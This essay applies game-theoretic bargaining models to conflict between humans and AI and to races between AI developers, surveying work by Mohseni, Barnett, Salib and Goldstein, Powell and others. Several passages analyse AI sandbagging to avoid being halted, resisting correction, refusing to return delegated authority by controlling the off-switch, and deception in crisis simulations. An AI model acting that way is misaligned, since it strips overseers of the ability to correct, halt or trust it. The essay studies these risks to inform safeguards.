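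People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist correction. In a further version of the model, humans value this ability as well as consumption. An AI with strong bargaining power lets them keep the ability only if it cares enough about them, and it has to care more if they are more likely to use it. The amount of care required doesn't grow with the AI's capability or depend on its goals being insatiable. Keeping this ability matters for the transfer of power because an AI that humans can still correct has not permanently taken control of resources, however many it manages.

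### Cheap to satisfy, or easy to ignore

With enough growth, an AI might be able to satisfy humans by giving up very little. If resources become a hundred times as productive in human hands, x_h falls to 0.01. Mohseni grants this but answers that the AI would still need a reason to give anything up. An AI that doesn't need, fear or care about humans still loses a little output on everything it leaves them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although the country was becoming rich enough to keep many more.

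Growth matters more if the AI cares somewhat. In the example with s = 4 and κ = 1, the required weight was just over 0.4. If s and κ grow by the same factor, the required weight stays there instead of approaching 1. People who rely on growth therefore reject the premise of insatiable goals, since they expect the resources required for human needs to fall faster than the AI finds new uses for resources. Even if they are right, they have shown only that humans can live well. At x_h = 0.01, humans are as well off as before, but the AI directs 99 percent of the resources.

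Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that a powerful AI would have much reason to harm people. He points out that hunter-gatherers today rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans because they control so little. As humans lose influence, AI systems would find it easier to harm them but gain less from it. In the model's terms, humans might lose nothing if bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts that they would then keep their baseline, but notes that an AI can hurt them without attacking, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Barnett considered a similar worry, that AI might treat humans as humans treat wild animals when they clear a forest, but thought it unlikely.

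Barnett's larger argument is that law and trade make shared values unnecessary. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips and is about as capable as a human could be shut down for theft or violence, but with a legal job it could earn wages and buy paperclips. A far more capable AI could earn more. Humans would live on their capital and on government payments. He argues that AI systems would respect human property because they too need predictable laws, and because each of them will eventually become obsolete and want the law to protect it then.

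Barnett expects other AI systems to keep enforcing the law, so he denies that an AI would eventually lose almost nothing by attacking humans. Mohseni replies that the outcome would then depend on whether those enforcers care about humans. AI systems could also agree to protect one another's property and exclude humans, much as earlier societies protected some people's property but denied that right to slaves and married women. Supporters of property rights reply that humans would be hard to exclude if AI developed within the human legal system.

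A critic of Barnett argued that bargaining could turn into extortion. If all AI systems would gain by taking what humans own, the peaceful alternative is for humans to hand over enough to prevent a war. As the AI systems stand to lose less from a war and humans have less to offer, the terms get worse for humans. Eventually the AI systems might offer a painless death to people who don't resist. Even this would be better for both sides than fighting, so it would be within the bargaining range.

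Barnett answered that extortion was possible but would not leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much value. This assumes that humans will get enough of the added value to stay above their baseline. Total value can grow while humans fall below it, as they did with the strong bargainer that could produce nothing without them. Barnett thinks the future could be bright for humans even if beings with quite different preferences eventually fill the universe, and he doesn't claim that humans will keep most of the power.

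### Contracts in place of a peace treaty

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein make the most detailed proposal for peace through trade. They want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They are concerned about AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals and that are powerful enough to be dangerous, but not powerful enough to defeat humans easily.

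They begin with a game in which humans and AI each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. Humans and AI can't solve this with a contract not to fight, because the winner of the war could destroy the courts that would enforce it.

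Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. Both sides have a reason to continue trading because both benefit. In the model, each side gains 3 units per trade, and after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 units it could have won by a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut AI systems down would be less reliable, because it would benefit AI only at humans' expense and humans would be tempted to break it.

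The result depends on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth even 0.06 percent less to a party than the one before, its total gain from trades that start at a value of 3 can never exceed 5,000. A surprise attack then remains tempting however long the trade continues. Even when both parties are patient, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help here, because it would signal that humans intend to trade.

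Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, even if AI became better than humans at everything. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then fail, and that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate either.

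They therefore reply to the model of independent AI by denying that human work will soon lose its value. They may be right, but humans will stay above their baseline only if their work is worth more to the AI than the share of resources they need. An AI won't give up a quarter of the world's resources for human help that adds only 5 percent to what it could produce alone.

Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal to prevent a catastrophic war. It would do little by itself to keep humans in control, since every contract can benefit both sides while giving the AI more to spend on its own goals. If AI systems save and invest more of their earnings than people do, they could come to own most of the world through trades that nobody regrets. To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI a right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, and they suggest that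 AI systems should lose their legal protections if they use their wealth to become more able to harm humans. They also argue that fines can deter an AI that has property to lose, but this would work only if humans still had enough power to collect them.

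## Private information about strength, cost and aims

In the examples so far, each party knew how strong the other side was and how much that side would lose in a fight. In real disputes the parties often have to guess, and a careful party may make a demand that it knows could lead to conflict.

### A demand that might be too high

Suppose again that A and B both want a prize worth 1, that A would win a fight with probability 0.5, and that fighting would cost A 0.1. B knows its own cost of fighting, but A knows only that it is 0.05 with probability q and 0.3 otherwise. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. B will accept any demand up to 0.5 plus its own cost, which is 0.55 if its cost is low and 0.8 if its cost is high. A therefore chooses between these two demands.

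| | A demands 0.55 | A demands 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| B's cost is 0.05 | Deal: A 0.55, B 0.45 | Conflict: A 0.4, B 0.45 |
| B's cost is 0.3 | Deal: A 0.55, B 0.45 | Deal: A 0.8, B 0.2 |

The smaller demand gives A 0.55 for certain. The larger one gives A, on average,

0.8(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.8 − 0.4q.

The larger demand is worth more to A than the 0.55 from the smaller one if q is below 0.625. If q is 0.4, for example, the larger demand is worth 0.64, so A makes it, and 40 percent of the time B has a low cost and they fight. Compared with the smaller demand, A gains 0.09 on average and B loses 0.15. The net loss of 0.06 is the combined cost of a fight, 0.15, multiplied by the 40 percent chance of one.

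*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) gives the general rule for two states. If B's cost is either c_L or c_H, A takes the risk when the probability of the higher cost is above (c_L + c_A)/(c_H + c_A), which is 0.375 here. A is more cautious when its own cost is larger. If a fight would cost A 0.9 instead of 0.1, A would need to be at least 79 percent sure that B's cost is high. If A were 90 percent sure, it would still take the risk, even though a fight would cost it almost as much as the prize is worth.

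### Why B can't just say so

If B has a low cost, it could avoid a fight by convincing A of this. But if B has a high cost, it would also want A to think its cost is low, because it would then get 0.45 instead of 0.2. Either type can announce a low cost without giving anything up, so both would, and A would learn nothing from the announcement.

Turning down the first demand doesn't prove much either. If A usually followed a refusal with a better offer, a B with a high cost would refuse too and wait for that offer. Only a high-cost B accepts 0.8, so accepting does reveal B's cost. Fey and colleagues find that A still has no reason to demand more afterwards, because 0.8 is already the most that a high-cost B will give up.

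Hard evidence would be more convincing than words, but it can be dangerous to share. *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) mentions rebel groups that could prove their strength but prefer to keep it secret. If a group reveals where its money comes from, the government learns which sources to cut off.

### Rivals who build AI

Companies or states that compete to build AI likewise know more than their rivals about what their own systems can do, how much safety they would sacrifice by moving faster, and how willing they are to race. Capability affects a competitor's chance of winning, while the other two affect how bad a race would be for it. For example, a company whose engineers privately expect a race to end in disaster would accept poor terms to avoid one, so it has reason to look confident.

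The two companies in the earlier race could run into this problem. If skipping a month of safety work left a company with a 40 percent chance of controlling its AI, it would skip the work unless both companies agreed to delay. If skipping left it with a 30 percent chance, it would do the work anyway. But a company with the 30 percent chance might still want compensation for delaying, such as a larger share of the market, and would get it only by claiming that its chance was 40 percent. If its rival suspects a bluff and refuses to compensate a company whose claim is true, the two companies race.

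Developers can also have reasons to overstate or understate their capability. A company that has fallen behind might exaggerate to win concessions, while the leader might hide a breakthrough so that rivals don't speed up or try to steal it. A rival therefore can't correct for dishonesty by assuming that everyone exaggerates. Proving a capability can also be risky, since a convincing demonstration may help a rival copy the system.

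Fey and colleagues model states in a crisis. Their reasoning applies to AI companies only if the companies can bargain, which competition law may prevent, and if each developer knows its own position. If no one can tell how safe a system is, its developer has no private information about its safety to reveal.

### Humans and AI

Information problems may be worse between humans and AI than between two human rivals. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and gives three reasons the two sides could disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems' inner workings are hard to interpret, and AI systems may analyze evidence differently from humans.

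Suppose a war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. If humans think they would win with probability 0.7, they will insist on more than 0.6 of the prize. If the AI thinks humans would win with probability 0.4, it will offer them less than 0.5. No split satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.3 and the total cost of war is only 0.2.

Goldstein gives examples of why the estimates could be so far off. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, humans and AI have no previous wars to learn from, and a biological weapon that would kill people might do nothing to a computer. But the two sides could still settle if they shared this uncertainty and each thought the odds were even. Goldstein accepts this, and adds that humans may be overconfident because they assume that AI will always be docile. People who are certain of victory would insist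 on at least 0.9 in this example. Either side could also bluff, and bluffs work better when nobody has reliable estimates to check them against.

Goldstein's point about different ways of analyzing evidence goes beyond private information, because two sides could share everything they know and still draw different conclusions from it. He therefore recommends building AI systems that analyze information in ways similar to ours, as well as measuring their capabilities more carefully.

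Parties that bluff usually exaggerate their strength, but Mohseni considers an AI that pretends to be weaker than it is, because humans would halt it if they knew how capable it was. Suppose 20 percent of AI systems are highly capable, and half of these are misaligned. Humans gain 1 from letting a weak AI or a capable aligned AI continue, but lose 3 from letting a capable misaligned one continue. If they know only that an AI is capable, they expect to lose 1 by letting it continue, so they halt it. Suppose also that continuing is worth 1 to an AI, and that tests catch half of the systems that hide their capability.

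A capable AI then has a 50 percent chance of continuing if it hides its capability, compared with none if it is honest. It will hide if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 0.5. This holds whether or not the AI is aligned, so hidden capability is not evidence of misalignment. One in nine of the systems that appear weak will be highly capable. Humans still let these systems continue because most of them are weak, but the evaluations no longer identify the highly capable ones, the information humans need most.

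An aligned AI in this model has even more reason to hide its capability, because it cares about humans and expects to benefit them if it isn't halted. This assumes that alignment means caring about how well humans do. An AI that was reliably honest, or that obeyed an owner who wanted the truth, would reveal its capability and accept being halted. The result also requires that capable systems make up less than two thirds of all systems, with these numbers, so that humans keep trusting the ones that look weak. The model shows what incentives a halting rule could create, not how existing systems behave, although Mohseni cites research in which language models could be made to underperform deliberately on capability tests.

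### Can AI advisers supply the missing information?

An optimist might reply that these problems come from human ignorance, and that AI advisers will know much more than we do. Advisers could correct some mistakes. For example, an honest AI with access to a government's records could tell the government that it had overestimated its army, which would help with the overconfidence that worries Goldstein.

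But A made no mistake in the worked example. At q = 0.4, even a perfect adviser without access to B's private information would calculate that the larger demand is worth 0.64 and recommend it. B's own adviser would know B's cost, but A would have no more reason to trust that adviser than to trust B.

Partial information can even make conflict more likely. Suppose q is 0.7, so A makes the smaller demand and there is never a fight. Then suppose that in half of all cases an adviser finds proof that B's cost is low. In the other half it finds nothing, and the chance of a low cost falls to 40 percent. A then makes the larger demand, and 40 percent of these cases end in a fight. The overall chance of conflict rises from zero to 20 percent, although A's average payoff also rises, from 0.55 to about 0.6. An adviser that could always identify B's type would bring the chance of conflict back to zero.

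### What happens when language models bargain

Several experiments have tested language models as negotiators. In the largest described here, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. One model played a buyer who knew the demand for a product, another played a seller who didn't, and they negotiated a quantity and a payment. The prompts explained the rules and the probabilities, but not which contract to offer or how to learn from the other side's offers.

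The models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. If delay reduces the gain from trade, the time they took used up between 21 and 34 percent of the largest possible gain. The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but found better contracts. They never agreed to a contract that lost money for one party, which the weakest models did in 19.2 percent of negotiations.

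These results suggest that private information may delay agreement between AI negotiators rather than prevent it. However, a buyer who walks away from a sale gets nothing, whereas a state that rejects a settlement still has a chance of winning everything. Fey and colleagues point out that a buyer has private information about how much the deal is worth to it, while a state has private information about how well it would do without a deal. A high agreement rate in trade is therefore weak evidence about whether the same models would avoid a war.

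Giving a negotiator more information doesn't always help it either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told language models what the other side valued in a deal with several parts. The models understood these preferences early and accurately, but the informed side didn't reliably do better and often gave up more than it got. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than each side's preferences did.

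Other models reveal too much. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers run by several small OpenAI models often disclosed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. Human negotiators settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range, while two of the models tended towards the seller's minimum of $225,000 whether they were buying or selling. A negotiator that disclosed its owner's private information would reduce the risk of conflict, since a high-cost B could no longer pretend its costs were low. But the owner would get worse terms, and would probably switch to a negotiator that kept the information private.

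A neutral go-between could reveal less. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a test in which a buyer and a seller learn nothing about each other, everything, or only whether some price would benefit both. Knowing whether such a price exists is useful in a sale, because the seller's cost may be higher than the buyer's value. In the basic model of conflict, however, both sides already know that a mutually beneficial split always exists. They would need to learn which splits would benefit both, and a party has reason to misstate this.

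People may also ignore good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three without knowing what the chips were worth to the others. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third an AI delegate could act for the player. More players preferred the adviser (44 percent) than the delegate (19 percent), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The evidence that delegating helped the individual player was only suggestive. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in all three games, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or rejected them.

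This supports Byrnes's doubt that leaders would listen to wise advisers. It also suggests that people might get the full benefit of AI negotiators only by letting them decide. Doing so doesn't threaten human control as long as people can take the decision back.

Simulated crises give less reason for optimism than trading games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarizes a study by Payne in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played out nuclear crises over more than 300 turns. The models deceived their opponents, and all of them readily used nuclear threats or weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which models ran eight countries for 14 days. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. No lives depended on these decisions, and real governments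 might instruct their advisers differently. But the simulations suggest that models able to see through a bluff can also be good at bluffing.

### A helper that does harm

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an informed and well-meaning AI can hurt the person it helps. The proof uses two small games between a defender and an attacker who knows the AI is there.

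In the first game, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess lowers its payoff by 10, so without help it declines. The attacker's best response then gives the defender 3. If an AI privately tells the defender which situation it is in, the defender guesses, because a correct guess always gives it 1 more than declining. The attacker expects this and changes its move, which leaves the defender with only 2. The defender would like to promise not to use the AI's information, but nobody would believe the promise.

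The second game is closer to a dispute about strength. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Then an AI arrives that wants to help the defender and can publicly prove the defender's strength. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But if the defender is weak, the AI stays silent, and the attacker infers the weakness and makes a major attack, so the defender loses 10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. An AI that could commit in advance to saying nothing would avoid this loss.

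Mattsson and colleagues show that such games exist, but not that they are common. Still, the second game matters for proposals to have AI systems verify rivals' capabilities. Once one company can prove that it is ahead, its competitors can no longer stay silent to hide that they are behind.

### Advisers with something to gain

Now suppose the adviser no longer wants what its user wants but profits from conflict, like a lawyer who earns more if a case goes to trial. If q is really 0.7, A should make the smaller demand, but an adviser that reports 0.4 can get A to make the larger one. The chance of conflict then rises from zero to 70 percent, but A's average payoff falls only from 0.55 to 0.52, so A might not notice from a few disputes that the advice was bad.

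An AI adviser could have a stake in a dispute because its provider sells services to both sides, or because the AI has aims of its own and would get wider authority in an emergency. A user who suspects this can ignore the advice, but then has to guess again. Consulting a second adviser helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias. Providers' models already differ in ways that users might not expect. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves under the same kind of prompt, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70 percent with Alibaba's. A company could deliberately favour one side in a similar way, though this result doesn't show that either company intended to.

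The conflict of interest is greatest when humans ask an AI what AI systems can do. If an honest answer could lead humans to halt that AI, it has the same reason to understate its abilities as the systems in Mohseni's model.

### Inspection and delay

Inspection can solve part of the problem. If B could prove its cost in the worked example, A would demand 0.55 from a low-cost B and 0.8 from a high-cost one, and they would never fight. At q = 0.4, A's average payoff would rise from 0.64 to 0.7. A low-cost B would get 0.45 with or without inspection, so A might have to offer it a larger share, such as 0.5, to let inspectors in. A would still do better than without inspection. But at q = 0.7, where A would otherwise make the smaller demand of both types, a high-cost B would lose from inspection and oppose it.

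For AI systems, better tests also make hiding less attractive. In the example based on Mohseni's model, an AI with a 50 percent chance of being detected hides if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 0.5. When the chance of detection rises to 90 percent, it hides only if the reduction is less than 0.1. Mohseni advises against halting AI on the basis of capability alone, because a capable AI then has nothing to gain from honesty. Even reliable inspection shows only the parties' current situation, not whether they will keep an agreement based on it.

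Private information also often delays agreement without preventing it. If A can make a new offer almost immediately after B refuses one, A can't credibly threaten to stick to a harsh demand, because B knows that a better offer will come soon. A therefore gains little by starting with a harsh demand, and the two sides should settle quickly. Economists call this the Coase conjecture. It helps explain why some researchers doubt that private information can cause long wars.

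Baliga and Sjöström find that this reasoning can fail when the secret is B's strength. Suppose a strong B would win with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.2, and fighting costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake. A strong B won't accept a share smaller than 0.6. If A is 80 percent sure that B is weak, A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it won't accept less than 0.6 either. These shares add up to more than 1, so A and a strong B can't settle until A becomes less sure that B is weak. In their model, this happens as A fights B for a long time without B collapsing, and faster negotiation doesn't remove the delay.

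Private information about strength is worrying in disputes about AI, because capability is a kind of strength. Companies in a race might also learn the truth about each other only after one of them has released a system it can't control. But models of private information explain only why the parties fail to reach a deal, not who or what gains what they lose.

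## Promises that cannot be kept as power shifts

Two sides can know everything about each other and still go to war. If one will be much stronger next year, it may have no way to convince the other that it will keep a deal they make today.

Powell thinks this problem explains some wars better than private information does. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions it hoped would satisfy him. As it learned more, it became confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough, and it fought. Powell admits that nobody can be sure whether Britain and Germany would have fought with full information. Private information is also a poor explanation for long civil wars, because after a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

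### A deal that one side will want to break

Suppose a declining side and a rising side have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. Both count next year's prize at 0.9 of its value because it comes later. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.8 this year, but only 0.2 next year. War costs each side 0.1, and whoever wins a war this year takes both prizes. Fighting now is therefore worth

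0.8 × (1 + 0.9) − 0.1 = 1.42

to the declining side. To keep the peace, the rising side can offer at most the whole of this year's prize, plus something next year. But next year a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining side, so a rising side that can dictate terms will leave it just 0.1. Peace is then worth

1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09.

Even if the declining side bargains better than that, the rising side could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 next year by fighting, and it won't accept less. This leaves at most 0.3 for the declining side, which raises the value of peace to at most 1.27. War is still better, so the declining side attacks.

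The attack gives the declining side 1.42 and the rising side 0.28, a total of 1.70 out of a possible 1.90. Both would do better if the declining side took all of this year's prize and half of next year's, which would give it 1.45 and the rising side 0.45. But next year the rising side could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would break a promise to settle for 0.5. The declining side knows this, so it attacks. Because the rising side is free to break its promise, it loses 0.17, while the declining side loses only 0.03.

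### How large a shift, and how fast

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if the rising side's payoff from fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the total value that peace saves. In the example, that payoff grows from 0.28 to 0.63 (next year's 0.7, discounted), an increase of 0.35, while peace saves only 0.2. If the declining side's chance of winning fell to 0.6 instead of 0.2, it would get at least 0.5 next year. Peace would then be worth at least 1.45 to the declining side, so it would not attack.

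In a version with a prize every year, war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prizes, and the chance of winning shifts once, by Δ. If the parties are patient, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a tenth of everything, a shift in power of just over 11 percentage points is enough to start one. If it would destroy 30 percent, the shift has to exceed 43 points. A more destructive war therefore takes a larger shift to start.

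Speed matters because the condition compares one period with the next. If war destroys a tenth of everything, a shift of 60 points in a single year would lead to war. If the same shift came in six yearly steps of 10 points, no step would be large enough to meet the condition, and the declining side could accept slightly worse terms each year.

Small concessions can add up to the loss of everything. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two sides bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. In each round, one side demands a little more, and the other must accept or fight. As long as small losses of territory cause only small losses of strength, they never fight. The side making the demands asks each time for just enough to leave the other indifferent between accepting and fighting.

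For example, suppose a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, each side values each round a tenth less than the one before, and war costs a side a tenth of what the whole territory is worth over all future rounds. The victim then gives up one hundredth of the territory per round. If it starts with half, it has a tenth left after 40 rounds. By then fighting is worth nothing to it, and the other side can demand the rest. At no point would the victim have been better off fighting. At the start, all these future losses reduce the value of its position by only a fifth, because most of them are far away.

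A jump in one side's strength can lead to war. A mountain pass might add little to a country's territory but a lot to its chance of winning a war, so the country that holds it can't give it up and trust its neighbour to demand nothing more. In Fearon's model, any such jump could cause a war between sufficiently patient parties. Powell finds that this depends on the losses from war becoming negligible to such parties. If war destroys a fixed fraction d, the chance of winning has to jump by at least d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points when d is a tenth.

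The example also assumed that the winner keeps both prizes forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that wars rarely settle matters so completely. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total victory for either side. If a war leaves the rising side free to keep rising, it is unclear what the declining side gained by fighting. If winning this year brought only this year's prize, war would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.79 to the declining side, well below the 1.09 it gets from peace. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of war. A country that sets a rival back six months by bombing its data centres may face the same problem again when the six months are over.

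### The price of keeping a peace

So far peace has cost nothing, but deterring an enemy forever can cost more than a single war. If both sides are patient and neither gains by attacking first, Powell finds that at least one of them prefers war when

d < m₁ + m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of total resources that the two sides spend on defence in each period. If each spends 6 percent and war would destroy 10 percent, one of them will want to fight. President Eisenhower worried about something like this in 1953. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that doing so indefinitely might cost so much that the country would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

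The parties to an agreement to restrain AI would also have to pay for monitoring and give up some of the benefits of faster progress for as long as the agreement lasted. A party might accept this for two years but not for fifty. If its rivals expect it to leave eventually, they have less reason to join.

### Rivals who would both like to pause

If two companies or states agree to pause AI development, either can get ahead by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. The agreement itself then causes the shift in power, because the side that keeps its word becomes weaker. Powell treats the advantage of striking first in the same way, since a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent a chance to strike.

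Suppose two equally matched rivals have agreed to pause, and a race between them would destroy a fifth of what they are competing for. If the pause holds, each expects half. If the side that breaks the pause first has a 60 percent chance of winning, breaking it is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so both prefer to wait. At 65 percent, breaking it is worth 0.52, so both prefer to break it. AI that speeds up AI research would make a head start more valuable, so it could turn the first case into the second.

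The same temptation affects how much each side delegates. A company could promise to have people review every important decision its AI makes. But from outside, a decision approved after an hour's thought looks much like one approved without reading. A rival that can't verify the reviews will suspect that they have become a formality, and may reduce its own to keep up. Both companies then hand more decisions to AI than either wanted. Owners whose AI still obeys them can take those decisions back, but an owner who does so alone falls behind.

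Promises between leaders and people on their own side may also lack credibility. Powell considers a country with a 70 percent chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the prize. The country as a whole should accept any settlement that gives it more than 63 percent of the prize, and its enemy would concede as much as 73 percent. But suppose its leader gets 80 percent of whatever the country has while he is in office and 20 percent afterwards, and is 90 percent likely to stay in office after a victory but only 50 percent likely after a settlement. He then needs a settlement of at least 93 percent, which is more than the enemy will concede, so he chooses war. His domestic opponents would gain by promising to look after him if he makes peace, but he has no reason to believe them. The head of an AI company who expects investors to replace him for agreeing to a pause is in a similar position.

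### Humans and an AI that is growing stronger

Goldstein expects commitment problems to be especially severe between humans and AI with goals of its own. One reason is that AI tends to improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, so humans can see that they are the declining side. AI systems may also acquire some abilities suddenly, or start to improve themselves. Sudden improvement is more dangerous, for the reason Fearon's model gives. Humans could respond with a preventive attack, as Israel did when it attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that expected such an attack might strike first.

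The most natural compromises between humans and AI would themselves shift power. An AI might want permission to improve itself, but every improvement humans allow makes it stronger in the next negotiation. Humans might want an off-switch, but an AI that accepts one can never again credibly refuse a demand. Goldstein compares these disputes with the one over the Golan Heights, high ground that gave a military advantage to whoever held it. His main remedy is to limit how quickly AI improves, particularly by restricting its ability to improve other AI.

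He also worries that if a war did start, neither side would know where to stop. Human enemies have often limited their wars without a written agreement, by stopping at a river or refusing to use poison gas. These limits work as focal points, obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

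An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that it would want protected in return for protecting ours. Its data centres may be inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without harming their own people. Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by giving AI systems territory, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. Giving AI territory permanently would be a small transfer of power to prevent a larger conflict.

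A lack of focal points makes a war worse but not necessarily more likely. If both sides expect a total war, they have more reason to avoid it. In the two-year example, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the value of war to the declining side from 1.42 to 0.92, less than that side would get from this year's prize alone.

Humans can stop an AI's rise without attacking it, by halting its development. Mohseni shows that they may do so even though both sides would be better off if development continued under a binding promise. Suppose humans have 30 percent of resources, for a payoff of 0.70 (compared with 0.63 before AI), and the AI produces 0.7. Continued development would make the AI ten times as capable and able to produce 90 percent of its full output without human help. If it then gave humans 35 percent of resources, their payoff would rise to 0.75 and its own output to 6.5. But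 the AI could produce 9 by ignoring humans, so without a binding promise it would leave them at most 10 percent, for a payoff of 0.33. Humans therefore halt development, and the AI gets 0.7 instead of 6.5.

This failure leaves humans in control, which fits the view that failed bargains waste resources without handing them to AI. But it assumes that humans can decide together to halt. If two rival powers each fear that the other will continue, both may continue even when they see the danger. Because they cannot rely on each other's promises, humans then lose the protection against AI that halting would have given them.

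Mohseni recommends creating ways to bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt its development. Later the AI would have more bargaining power, and might be clever enough to escape whatever enforces the terms. Humans wouldn't need to bind an AI that already cared enough about them.

### Getting delegated power back

Humans may also give an AI authority that they mean to take back later. For example, a government might let an AI run its power grid during an emergency, or a board might let one run the company until a race is over. Like the rising side in the two-year example, the AI is strong enough to refuse when it is supposed to give the authority back.

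If the AI only does what its owner wants, it will hand the authority back when asked. If the AI has its own goals, whether it does so depends on who would win if it refused. Suppose an owner lets an AI run 0.6 of its resources and keeps 0.4. As long as the off-switch works, the owner has a 95 percent chance of recovering everything in a fight. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.85 to the owner, much more than the 0.4 it has left, so its threat to fight is credible. The AI would expect to be worse off if it refused, so it returns what it was lent.

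Now suppose the 0.6 includes the communications and security systems that the owner would need to use the switch. The owner's chance of winning falls to 30 percent, and fighting is worth only 0.2, so the owner does better to keep its 0.4 and leave the AI in charge of the rest. The owner has delegated the same amount in both cases, but here that includes the means of enforcing the return.

This is one way to explain how the boards in Critch's story could safely cancel their meetings at first and later find the factories too well defended to close. To avoid this, owners would have to keep the off-switch, and the people and machines needed to operate it, outside anything the AI runs. They would also need people who can still do the AI's work, since an owner who can't run the grid without the AI loses a lot by switching it off. Regular practice would help show whether these arrangements still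 work. This takes money and time, so a competitor that skips it may get ahead.

An obedient AI doesn't remove this last problem. It will return control on request, but the owner may never dare to ask while a rival's AI is working at full speed. The owner still has power, because it could change its mind, but using that power would put it at a serious disadvantage.

### Inspection and small steps

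Inspection can make a pause between rivals more reliable if it catches cheating early enough for the other side to respond. In the race between two AI companies, each had a 25 percent chance of winning and staying in control if both delayed to do safety work, and 20 percent if both raced. A company that raced while the other delayed had a 26.7 percent chance. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheater, the other company immediately starts racing too, so that the cheater's chance falls to 20 percent. Cheating then lowers a company's overall chance of winning and staying in control if the probability of getting caught is above 25 percent, even without a fine.

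The same inspectors would be of little use if cheating brought a larger advantage. If racing alone gave a company a 45 percent chance, inspectors would have to catch more than 80 percent of cheaters. If the honest company could no longer catch up after learning of the cheating, even certain detection would not deter cheaters. Deterrence would then require a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of access to chips, and someone willing and able to impose it on a company or state that had just become much stronger.

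A treaty can reduce this difficulty by preventing the shift in power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, while people keep using current, safe systems. While the halt works, AI does not shift power toward either side, so neither has a reason to attack before the other becomes too strong. The commitment problem returns near the end of the halt if the parties expect one of them to restart faster.

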